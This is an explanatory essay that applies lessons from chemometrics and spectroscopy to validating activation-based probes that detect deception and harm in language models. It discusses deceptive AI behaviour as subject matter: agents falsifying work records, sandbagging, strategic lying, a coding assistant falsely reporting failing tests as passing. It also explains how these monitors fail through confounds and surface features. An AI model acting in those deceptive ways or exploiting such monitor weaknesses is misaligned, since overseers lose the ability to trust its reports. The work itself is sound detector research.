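# Validating Activation-Based Deception and Harm Detectors: Lessons from Spectroscopy

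## Spectra, activations and the classifiers trained on them

A language model computes thousands of internal values at every step as it reads or writes a text. An activation-based detector is a small statistical classifier that turns these values into a score meant to show whether the model is deceiving someone or producing harmful material. Developers want such detectors because the visible text may not be enough. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that models may learn to write innocuous-sounding text while deceiving. The detectors also add almost no computation because they use values the model has already computed, as Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI point out in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*.

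Chemists have faced the statistical side of this problem for decades. In chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical measurements, especially spectra, they classify samples using hundreds or thousands of correlated readings and a few dozen labelled examples. They have developed procedures for doing this and have long documented how it goes wrong. No published study appears to connect chemometrics directly to activation-based detectors, so applying its lessons to them relies on an analogy, which is only as strong as the resemblance between spectra and activations.

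### From spectra to a table

A spectrum records how strongly a sample absorbs light at each of many wavelengths. Near-infrared spectroscopy uses wavelengths from 780 to 2,500 nanometres, where the absorption comes from vibrating chemical bonds, mostly those between hydrogen and carbon, oxygen or nitrogen. Pellicorio, Colombo and Papetti (2026), in *Applications of NIR Spectroscopy and Chemometrics for Food Authentication and Safety*, place the O–H bond near 1,450 nm and again around 1,900–1,950 nm, so water added to milk changes the spectrum in those regions. In the ideal case the Beer–Lambert law holds:

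$$A = \varepsilon\, c\, l$$

Here $A$ is the absorbance, $c$ the concentration of the substance, $l$ the distance the light travels through the sample, and $\varepsilon$ a constant for that substance at that wavelength. Doubling the concentration doubles the absorbance, so a linear model is a sensible first choice.

Real food does not follow the law exactly. Light scatters off particles and pores, and the instrument drifts, so the whole curve can shift or tilt even when the chemistry has not changed. This nuisance variation, which is unrelated to the property being measured, can be large. *Comparison of wavelength selection methods for in-vitro estimation of lactate* (Mamouei, Budidha and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to estimate lactate optically, using 40 samples from 10 exercising people. The typical error was 2.21 mmol/l. Subtracting each person's baseline spectrum reduced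 it to 0.76 mmol/l, so most of the error had come from differences between people.

Chemometricians arrange a set of spectra in a table with $n$ rows, one per sample, and $p$ columns, one per wavelength, and give each row a label. Fordellone, Bellincontro and Mencarelli (2018), in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis*, used 162 olives of three varieties, with a reading every 2 nm from 1,100 to 2,300 nm, giving a 162 by 601 table. Neighbouring columns hold almost the same information because near-infrared bands are broad and overlap. In the olive data, two weighted combinations of the 601 columns accounted for about 97% of the variance.

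The table of Mamouei and colleagues has even more columns per row, with 47 lactate solutions each read at about 3,550 points. They call this the "small n, large p" problem and attribute it to the time and cost of preparing samples. Ordinary least squares regression fails on such tables because infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. In the table with 162 rows and 601 weights, for example, at least 439 independent adjustments to the weights leave every fitted value unchanged. Correlation between neighbouring columns makes the problem worse, since weight can move from one to the other with hardly any effect on the fit. *A Review of Machine Learning for Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* gives this as the reason near-infrared work needs other methods.

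### From activations to a table

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token it keeps a vector of numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and an activation is its value at a given layer and token. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 80 layers and a vector of 8,192 entries for each token, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

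Labelled texts can be turned into a table much as spectra can. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a model on every prompt in a dataset and kept the activation at the last token of one layer. This gives a table with one row per prompt and one column per entry of the activation vector. They did this for 113 classification tasks, including telling front-page headlines from others. For a deception detector, the rows are responses and the labels are "honest" and "deceptive". Instead of using the last token, some researchers average the activations over a response. Others give every token its own row, which adds rows but no independent cases.

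These columns are correlated too, though how strongly depends on the model. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) examined six models with vectors of roughly 5,000 entries. Thirty principal components, the weighted combinations of columns that capture the most variance, accounted for 40–90% of it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a wider spread. In models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where single entries reach about 8,000, one or two components could account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. Models such as Llama-3-8B, whose largest values grow gradually across layers to only 30–40 in the final ones, needed hundreds of components.

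In activations, a direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that the eight directions of highest variance had about a fifth as much effect on the model's predictions as random directions. Similarly, scattering can dominate a set of spectra while the chemical information is in a few small bumps.

### Two basic probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations while leaving the language model itself fixed. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

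$$s(h) = w^{\top}h + b$$

Logistic regression turns this score into a probability of deception, $1/(1+e^{-s(h)})$. It chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$J(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s(h_i)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for a deceptive response and $-1$ for an honest one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the same logistic loss, the first term, for probes that detect sabotage. It is small when deceptive responses get high scores and honest ones low scores. If a probe separates the training data perfectly, multiplying all its weights by two lowers the loss further, so without some restraint the weights grow forever. The second term, the L2 penalty, supplies the restraint by charging for the squared length of $w$, at a price $\lambda$. It also settles the weights that the data leave undetermined. Any part of $w$ that affects no training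 score costs something and gains nothing, so the best solution contains none of it.

Published penalty strengths are hard to compare because some authors sum the losses and others average them. In the software library scikit-learn, the parameter $C$ multiplies the loss, so a small $C$ means a heavy penalty. Tillman and Mossing found that $C = 0.001$, a thousandth of the library's default, worked best for raw activations.

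The other basic probe needs no optimisation. Take the mean activation of the deceptive responses, $\mu_{+}$, and of the honest ones, $\mu_{-}$, and use the line between them:

$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

A difference-of-means classifier labels a response deceptive if $w^{\top}h$ exceeds a threshold, where $h$ is the response's activation vector and $w$ is the difference between the class means. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes this classifier and logistic regression among its baselines for deception detection. PLS-DA, a standard classifier for spectra, also computes $w$ as its first direction when the data are centred.

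Researchers disagree about which direction is better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues for logistic regression, which uses every training activation and can separate classes that the difference in means separates poorly. Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue for the difference in means in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose that truth lies along one direction in the activations, and that statements also vary along a second direction that is unrelated to truth but not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts $w$ away from the truth direction to cancel the unrelated variation, which helps separate the training data. The difference in means averages that variation out.

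Marks and Tegmark tested the two probes on true and false statements and found them about equally accurate, but the difference-of-means directions had more causal influence on the model's output. Their argument assumes that the nuisance is spread evenly over both classes. If it differs between them, it is a confound and affects both probes.

### Measuring performance

A probe gives a score, and a decision needs a threshold. Recall is the share of deceptive responses that score above the threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that do. Balanced accuracy combines them:

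$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}{2}$$

Recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, trained probes to detect falsehoods that two Chinese models produce on censored political topics. On Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 85.7% of the untruthful responses but also 43.0% of the truthful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 71.3%. On the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe flagged only 68.7% of the untruthful responses, but its balanced accuracy was higher, at 82.7%, because it flagged only 3.2% of the truthful ones.

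AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(s(h_{+}) > s(h_{-})\right)$$

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, and it can hide a detector that nobody could use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on the records of AI agents that sometimes falsified their work. The falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, it caught 56.8% of the falsified records, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

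The two figures are compatible because AUROC covers every threshold, including many that produce far too many false alarms. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of deceptive cases that score above 99% of the harmless ones. Even at that rate, a service that handles a million honest responses a day would get ten thousand false alarms daily.

### The Goldowsky-Dill probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced a probe that later researchers often use as a baseline. The probe's training data come from earlier work by Zou and colleagues and consist of 306 pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same factual statement as the model's response, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal. One member instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other instructs it to pretend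 to be a dishonest person doing so. The researchers supply the statement instead of letting the model write it, so only the instruction differs within a pair.

They also leave the last five tokens of each response out of the training data. Natarajan and colleagues explain that the activations therefore stop at roughly "The blue whale is the", before the statement has become true or false, so the probe has to rely on whatever the instruction has changed inside the model. The label then indicates which instruction the model received, which may not be the same as whether the model was deceptive.

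Casademunt and colleagues rebuilt the probe to check their own code. Their version is a logistic regression with $\lambda = 10$ on layer 22 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. It takes activations normalised with statistics from the training data. They scored 1,000 control examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, and set the threshold at the value that 1% of them exceeded. On honest and deceptive responses in role-play scenarios, the probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 0.867 at the 1% false-positive rate, which matches the original results. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original probe also scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

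These are strong results for a probe trained on such simple sentences, although later tests on other data went much worse. The 1% refers to Alpaca, so it is not the share of honest role-play responses that the probe would flag.

### How far the two kinds of data resemble each other

All three tables have more columns than rows. The olive table has about 4 columns per row, the lactate table about 76, and the Goldowsky-Dill training set about 13 (8,192 columns and 612 rows, with one row per response). The columns are strongly correlated in both fields.

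Independent samples are also scarce in both fields, and datasets often have fewer of them than rows. An early lactate study described by Mamouei and colleagues had 45 samples from only five people. Tillman and Mossing built a set of 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from roughly 6,000 questions. Samples that share a person or a question form a group, and they provide less information than the same number of unrelated samples.

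Like spectra, activations contain nuisance variation, including traces of the response's topic, length and tone. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, which suggests that these traces affect the probes' scores.

Unlike the entries of an activation, wavelengths have a physical order and a physical meaning. Pellicorio and colleagues advise matching the wavelengths that a model relies on to known bond vibrations, as a guard against overfitting. Nobody can do this with an entry of an activation, and Kantamneni and colleagues note more generally that there is no ground truth for the concepts a language model uses. The order of the entries is also arbitrary, so one could shuffle the columns and train the same probe. Chemometric methods that smooth a curve or select a stretch of neighbouring wavelengths therefore have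 no direct equivalent for activations. Rules about splitting data or testing against chance depend only on the rows and labels, so the case for applying them to activations is much stronger.

New activations are also easier to collect than new spectra, because a probe builder only has to run the model again, whereas a spectroscopist needs another olive or another patient. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 8,916 responses from three models, largely with an automated pipeline. This is a real advantage over chemistry, but it is limited because the responses come from only about 1,500 questions and 15 role-played characters, and one of the researchers still had to check them by hand.

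The biggest difference is in the labels. Mamouei and colleagues could confirm the lactate in each solution with a separate analyser. A deception label depends on what a model believes, which no instrument measures, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues treat a model's occasional correct answers as evidence that it has the knowledge it usually suppresses. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, which they establish by sampling five answers per question. Both procedures are reasonable, but either could mislabel a response in a way that no later statistical analysis would reveal.

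Finally, developers retrain their models, and afterwards the same direction in the activations may no longer mean the same thing. In spectroscopy, this most resembles instrument drift or replacing one instrument with another. Pellicorio and colleagues say that portable spectrometers can match laboratory ones if their models are built on representative, up-to-date data. Probes probably need such data too, though drift is usually gradual and retraining may change everything at once.

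### An invented dataset

To illustrate these proportions, suppose a team writes 50 scenarios in which a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B has some reason to deceive. In one, a coding assistant has left two tests failing and its user asks whether everything passes. The team collects two honest and two deceptive responses for each scenario, 200 in all. It then averages the activations over the tokens of each response, separately at each of the 80 layers.

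One layer gives a table of 200 rows and 8,192 columns, about 41 times as many columns as rows. Placing all 80 layers side by side gives 655,360 columns. The four responses to a scenario share its topic and much of its wording, so the rows form 50 independent groups rather than 200 independent samples. Because every scenario contributes equally to both classes, topic alone cannot separate honest from deceptive responses.

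AUROC on these data compares each of 100 deceptive responses with each of 100 honest ones, for 10,000 pairs. Only 200 of these pairs contain two responses to the same scenario. A false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to one honest response, so the threshold for that rate depends almost entirely on the one or two honest responses that score highest.

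## Defining the target and collecting samples that differ only in it

A detector's score is hard to interpret until its builders have written down what a high score should mean. A usable claim specifies the model, the situation and the behaviour, such as "when this model reports on its own coding work, answers that contradict the test results it has seen score higher than accurate ones". That claim determines which responses are positive cases, which are fair negatives, and what evidence a label needs. "Detects deception" is too broad to determine any of these, because it covers several behaviours that often occur separately.

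In the invented example, a coding assistant has left two tests failing when its user asks whether everything passes. The table lists three targets that its answer could illustrate and two more that concern harm.

| Target | Example | What a label requires |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | The assistant misreads the test log and answers that everything passes | The test results |
| A statement the model believes false | It reads the log correctly and gives the same answer | The results, and evidence of what the model believes |
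| An intent to mislead | It answers, truthfully, that the new feature's tests pass, to keep the user from asking about the others | Evidence of both belief and aim |
| A harmful request | A user asks for code that steals passwords | The request |
| A harmful response | The assistant writes the code | The response |

Deception differs from falsehood, because a model can give a false answer by misreading something and can mislead with a true one. A model can also respond harmlessly to a harmful request by refusing it, so a probe that reads the last token of the request, before the model responds, cannot show whether the model helped.

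### Why deception labels are hard to justify

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling a response as strategically deceptive is therefore a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, and a single conversation is rarely enough to establish either.

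Deception is strategic when it is chosen for its effect on what someone else believes, as when a poker player bluffs. Other deceptive behaviour is a reflex or a habit. An opossum plays dead whenever it feels threatened, and a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Finding out whether the dog is being strategic requires varying the circumstances, for example by checking whether it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model is probably carrying out a trained response, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A detector that works on such a model might miss strategic deception entirely, and one that works on strategic deception might miss the trained response.

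Role-play causes a second difficulty, because a model playing a part may be writing fiction rather than deceiving anyone. Ordinary assistants seldom deceive unprompted, so researchers put them in fictional situations that encourage it. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents after an incident nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its ramrod posture and steady voice, then assured the President that the documents were safe. Under MASK's rules this response is dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. The insider-trading test on which the Goldowsky-Dill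 probe scored well is ambiguous in the same way because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. By contrast, a single request to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake, but a researcher who compared that claim with Gemini's usual answer would have labelled it a lie.

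A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a statement that it intends to deceive, and Smith and colleagues accept labels based on such statements as sound for current models. With these labels, however, every positive case contains an explicit statement of intent, so a probe that responds only to such statements would get a perfect score.

None of this shows that deception probes fail. Smith and colleagues say that a detector trained on role-play might generalise to strategic deception, but that nobody could currently demonstrate it. This matters if a developer is to halt a deployment because of a probe's score.

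### Narrowing the target to knowing falsehoods

One option is to define the target without reference to intent. *Telling FIBS* describes probes for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief. The conversation may contain clear evidence, such as a tool's output. The model may say the opposite once a minimal change to the prompt removes some pressure to lie. Or the model may have had to learn the belief to fit its training data. The FIBS training set relies on evidence in the conversation, so anyone can check a label by reading the transcript.

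The narrower target has drawbacks. It excludes true statements that mislead, and Smith and colleagues point out that their objections still apply in a weaker form. A model can produce a falsehood by reflex, it is unclear whether a character's lines in a story are false statements by the model, and beliefs still shift with context. Even so, the narrower target seems the better choice for most detectors a team could build now, because a log that shows two failures is much firmer evidence than any theory of what the assistant wanted. A team that chooses this target should call the result a falsehood detector.

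Labels are less reliable when the evidence for a lie is a change of answer under pressure. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally, asked again under pressure, and treated contradictions as candidate lies. They then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information, which changed about 25% of the labels. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a text differently when the text appears to be its own, 46% of the labels were unstable. Randomness was part of the problem with sycophancy labels. Adding a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed the answer in either direction, and the original rule counted every chance move towards the user as sycophancy. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole models as lie detectors, but the same errors would affect a probe trained on these labels.

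### What label errors do to a measured score

Suppose the two classes are the same size, a detector is right with probability $A$, and each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the detector's mistakes. The detector agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A_{\text{measured}} = A(1-e) + (1-A)e = A(1-2e) + e$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a detector that is 95% accurate appears 90.5% accurate. If 25% are wrong, it appears 72.5% accurate, and a perfect detector would appear only 75% accurate.

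AUROC follows the same formula, with $A$ now standing for the true AUROC. When a response labelled deceptive is compared with one labelled honest, both labels are right with probability $(1-e)^2$, and the detector's ranking then agrees with the labels with probability $A$. Both labels are wrong with probability $e^2$, in which case the ranking agrees with them with probability $1-A$. If exactly one label is wrong, the two responses belong to the same class, and the probability of agreement is $1/2$. The overall probability of agreement, which is the measured AUROC, is again $A(1-2e)+e$.

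Label errors distort false-positive rates more. If the true rate is $F$ and the recall is $R$, the measured rate is $(1-e)F + eR$. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 87% appears to have a rate of 5.3% when 5% of labels are wrong. In the invented dataset, about five of the 100 responses labelled honest would really be deceptive, and a good detector would rank them near the top. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would therefore rise to these responses' scores, and the detector would miss many real cases.

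All of this assumes independent errors. If the labeller and the detector make the same mistakes, measured accuracy goes up instead. For example, a judge might label all role-play as lying, and a probe might also fire on role-play. They would agree on every wrong case, and no formula could recover the true accuracy from the measured one.

Chemists have a similar problem with their reference method, the laboratory analysis that supplies the "true" value for each spectrum. When the errors are independent and average zero, their squares add:

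$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{measured}}^2 = \text{RMSE}_{\text{true}}^2 + s_{\text{ref}}^2$$

RMSE is the root-mean-square error of the spectral model, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the typical error of the reference method. If the reference method is typically off by 0.4 mmol/l, a model that is truly off by 0.3 mmol/l appears to be off by 0.5 mmol/l. A chemist can estimate $s_{\text{ref}}$ by analysing portions of one sample repeatedly, and can check for a constant bias by analysing a standard of known concentration.

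A probe builder can estimate label error by repeating the labelling. Two independent labellers who each err at rate $e$ disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of the cases, or 9.5% when $e$ is 5%. If the original and revised labels in the work of Hopkins and colleagues are treated as two such sets, the 25% of labels that changed would imply an error rate of about 15% in each, although the revised labels are probably better. Checking labels against a known standard is harder. *Telling FIBS* reports label noise of 0.74%, but this is measured against the judgement of another language model, Claude Fable 5, which could share a misconception with the original labellers. The nearest thing to a known standard may be a model organism whose beliefs researchers have separately verified, as in *Did you lie?* (2026).

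### The ovarian cancer test

Accurate labels are not enough if the classes also differ in some other way. The best-known example involving spectra is a blood test for ovarian cancer, where biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses. More than 80% of patients are diagnosed at a late stage, when about 35% survive five years. More than 90% survive that long when the cancer is found at stage I, so an early test would save many lives.

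In *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) used mass spectrometry to look for a blood test for the disease. In their version, a laser knocks charged molecules off a chip coated with blood serum, and the molecules fly down a tube, the lighter ones arriving first. This gives a spectrum of intensities at 15,200 mass-to-charge ratios (m/z). They took spectra from 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 unaffected women. A search algorithm tried small sets of m/z values, kept the sets that best separated the two groups and recombined them, ending with a set of five.

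They then applied the pattern to a held-out test set of 116 samples whose diagnoses they had masked. It identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at stage I, and correctly classified 63 of the 66 women without cancer. The design appears careful, since the paper also states that patients' and controls' samples were intermingled on the same chips and that the operators did not know which was which.

The group also posted its spectra online, together with those of two later experiments. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) reanalysed all three sets in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*. In the original data, the 16 spectra from women with benign disease looked quite unlike the cancer and healthy spectra, which resembled each other. This difference disappeared when the group later ran the same blood samples on a different type of chip. The 16 odd spectra closely resembled those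 from the second chip type. Baggerly and colleagues inferred that the laboratory had changed its procedure partway through the first experiment, perhaps by switching chips.

The third dataset, with 162 cancers and 91 healthy controls, gave clearer evidence. Two m/z values, 2.79 and 245.2, separated the groups perfectly. Both are in a region of instrument and chemical noise, and no biological difference could produce a signal at 2.79. The two groups must have been processed differently, and a processing difference that shows in the noise can affect the rest of the spectrum.

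This evidence is stronger against some of the three experiments than others. The change of procedure in the original data affected the benign cases, and the separation by noise appeared in a dataset collected later. Baggerly and colleagues could not rerun the original analysis of cancer against healthy, because the background had already been subtracted from the posted spectra. The original result could therefore have been partly real.

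*Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (Baggerly, Coombes and Morris, 2007) quotes the first rebuttal, which was that the laboratory had mixed the cases and controls at random, so the low-mass signal must be biological. Baggerly and colleagues replied that by December 2004 the project had stated on its website that the third set of samples was not randomised. In a further dataset from a better instrument, the laboratory had run all the controls before all the cancers, and a breakdown had mainly affected the later runs. The original researchers answered that they had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise that experiment.

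In *Importance of Communication Between Producers and Consumers of Publicly Available Experimental Data*, Liotta, Lowenthal and colleagues (2005) also objected to how the criticism came about, arguing that analysts could have avoided inappropriate conclusions by talking to the people who produced the data. In MDedge's *Controversy Erupts Over Proteomics Studies*, they add that one aim of the experiments was to see how changes of process altered the spectra. This reasonably explains why the datasets disagree, but it does not make the diagnostic claim valid, because a difference that coincides with the diagnosis confounds it whether or not the difference was planned.

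Another group seemed to have replicated the result when it reported that 18 m/z values chosen on the second dataset separated the third perfectly. Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 values picked at random did nearly as well, because the third dataset was easy to classify. At 13 of the 18 original values, the signal was higher in cancer in one dataset but lower in cancer in the other. *Signal in Noise* (2005) concludes that the published method did no better than chance on the new data.

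Holding out test samples had not protected the researchers. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) explains why this happens in chemometrics generally. When researchers split one block of data, the test part is independent only of what they do after the split, so anything that happened while they were producing the data affects both parts. The instrument itself was not the problem, since *Reproducibility of SELDI Spectra Across Time and Laboratories* (2011) later found that instruments of this type give many reproducible peaks if the data are properly processed.

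### The same mistake with language models

Model identity can be a confound for detectors, as sample processing can in spectroscopy. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied the detection of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Their classifiers used text embeddings, vectors that summarise a finished text, rather than the activations of the model that wrote it. Recall was 89% when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when both came from the same model. The classifiers could also tell one model's honest text from another's, which showed that they had been detecting model identity. The drop to 2% may not carry over to probes, because activations might carry a deception signal that finished text lacks. But probes would face the same confound, since activations differ between models even more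 obviously than prose does.

Probes for harmful requests have a related problem, this time with evidence from activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but on two unseen collections of harmful prompts, the probes caught at most 43%, and in one case none.

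To find out why, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40–80% of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

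Even detectors that used activations from the models' first layer, which does little processing of meaning, reached accuracies of 94–98% on the original datasets. This resembles the separation at m/z 2.79. In both cases, measurements that should contain little information about the target separated the classes well, which suggests that the classes also differ in something else.

Wang and colleagues' experiments do not establish their further conclusion that superficial learning is inherent to probing. Every probe they trained saw harmful prompts from one source and harmless prompts from another, so nothing in training penalised it for using style. When asked directly, the models classified the same kinds of prompts with at least 96% accuracy, so they could evidently recognise harm. It would have been a better test of the method to train a probe on sentences about bombs and sentences about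 bread that were otherwise identical.

A signal can survive controlling for format. The LessWrong post *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a difference-of-means direction that separates prompts framed as evaluations from prompts framed as real use. Its AUROC was about 0.99 on held-out questions with familiar framings and about 0.81 on new framings with matched formats. The null comparisons reached about 0.64, so a real signal remained, though it was much weaker than the 0.99 suggested.

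### Collecting the responses

Matched pairs are the main remedy. Both samples in a pair should come from the same version of the same model, share a scenario, and ideally differ only in the target. In the invented dataset, the team could sample the assistant repeatedly from one prompt until they had both honest and deceptive answers. This removes differences in topic, as well as the differences in instruction that remain in the Goldowsky-Dill pairs.

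It leaves a difference in wording. Honest answers report that two tests fail and deceptive ones report that everything passes, so a probe could do perfectly by detecting the word "passes". The team can prevent this by adding a version of each scenario in which all the tests really do pass:

| | Answer: "everything passes" | Answer: "two tests fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Log shows two failures | False | True |
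| Log shows no failures | True | False |

Neither the log nor the answer now predicts the label on its own, so a classifier has to use the relation between them. With one response per cell, the dataset still has 200 responses, half of them false. *Telling FIBS* similarly crosses a truthful or false first answer with a truthful or false reply to a follow-up question.

Models will rarely report failures that did not happen, so the team may have to write some answers itself. A model's activations could differ between its own text and text it did not produce. If the team wrote only the false answers, the probe could detect authorship instead, so the team should write the same share of answers in every cell. It should also test the probe on answers that the model produced freely, because the detector will be used on answers of that kind.

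The next differences to control are length and format. If deceptive answers include more reassurance, they will be longer, and averaging activations over a response does not remove the traces of its length. The team can sample extra responses and keep pairs of similar length with the same use of lists and code blocks. Truncating the longer response is riskier because it may remove the false statement. However, if real deceptive answers are usually long, a heavily matched dataset no longer represents them. A sensible compromise is to train on matched data and report results separately on an unmatched set.

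The ovarian case shows why samples should be processed in random order. The same reasoning should apply to activations, though none of the language-model studies above tests it. A team that generates its honest responses in March and its deceptive ones in April may have changed the sampling settings, the chat template or the software in between. Teams should therefore shuffle the full list of planned responses before generating any, shuffle again before extracting activations, and record the settings for every row. Anyone who labels the responses should see the log and the answer but not the condition meant to produce them.

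The team can then check whether the precautions worked by comparing honest responses with other honest responses. Lin and colleagues recommend this test for detectors of deceptive text, and it applies equally to probes. The team could rerun its 50 scenarios without the incentive to deceive, keep one honest response from each, and compare the detector's scores on these with its scores on 50 honest responses given under the incentive. If the detector responds only to falsehood, the AUROC should be near 0.5. With 50 independent responses on each side, chance gives a standard deviation of about 0.06, so 0.58 could easily arise by chance, but 0.8 would mean the detector is responding to the incentive. Permutation tests can make this judgement more exact.

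### Scores to beat without activations

Camacho's general rule is to report relevant baselines. For a probe, the most informative baselines use no activations. The simplest uses only the number of tokens in each response. A stronger one counts words and short phrases. Wang and colleagues used such counts in a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each count as separate evidence. Its accuracy on their original datasets was 84–100%, mostly above 95%. A text-embedding classifier is stronger still. Each baseline must use the same training and test responses as the probe and should be tuned with comparable effort.

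Suppose that on some deception dataset, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.75, word counts give 0.93 and the probe gives 0.95. The only evidence that activations add anything is then the 0.02 gap between the probe and word counts, which could be due to chance if the dataset is small. The probe may still rely on something other than words, since two classifiers can reach the same answers by different routes, but showing this would require better-matched responses. On the crossed design above, a linear classifier on single-word counts should fall to about 0.5, so a clearly higher probe score would be evidence that activations add something beyond those counts.

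A probe on the last token of the prompt is another useful control, analogous to the noise region of a mass spectrum. A language model computes that activation before it writes anything, so if a true and a false answer follow exactly the same prompt, the activation is identical for both and the AUROC on such pairs must be 0.5. If the prompts differ between the classes, a high score at this token may mean that the probe is detecting the prompt. This is weaker evidence of a problem than a signal at m/z 2.79, however, because the activation might already encode a false answer before the model writes it.

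## Centring and scaling the measurements

A probe builder has to decide how to scale the columns of a table of activations. One column may vary by 50 from one response to the next and another by 1, and many classifiers give the first more influence for that reason alone. Chemometricians usually adjust the columns before fitting a model, and the adjustment they choose can change the result.

### Formulas and assumptions

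Let $x_{ij}$ be the entry for sample $i$ in column $j$, and let $\bar{x}_j$ and $s_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of column $j$ over the samples. The most common adjustments treat each column separately.

| Treatment | Formula | Assumption about where the information lies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring | $x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j$ | In differences between samples, and mostly in the columns that vary most |
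| Autoscaling | $\dfrac{x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j}{s_j}$ | Equally in every column, however little it varies |
| Pareto scaling | $\dfrac{x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j}{\sqrt{s_j}}$ | Somewhat more in the columns that vary most |
| Range scaling | $\dfrac{x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j}{\max_i x_{ij}-\min_i x_{ij}}$ | In changes relative to the largest change observed |
| Log transformation | $\log x_{ij}$, then mean-centring | In ratios, so that a doubling counts the same at any level |

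Pareto scaling reduces the differences in spread between columns but doesn't remove them. A column that varies 50 times as much as another still varies about seven times as much afterwards. Range scaling depends on only two samples per column, so one outlier can distort it. The logarithm is undefined at zero and exaggerates errors in readings near zero. It can't be applied directly to activations because many of their entries are negative.

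Other methods treat each spectrum by itself. The standard normal variate (SNV) subtracts the spectrum's own mean $m_i$ and divides by its own standard deviation $d_i$, both taken across the columns. Unit normalisation divides the spectrum by its length as a vector:

$$\text{SNV: } \frac{x_{ij}-m_i}{d_i} \qquad\qquad \text{unit norm: } \frac{x_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_k x_{ik}^2}}$$

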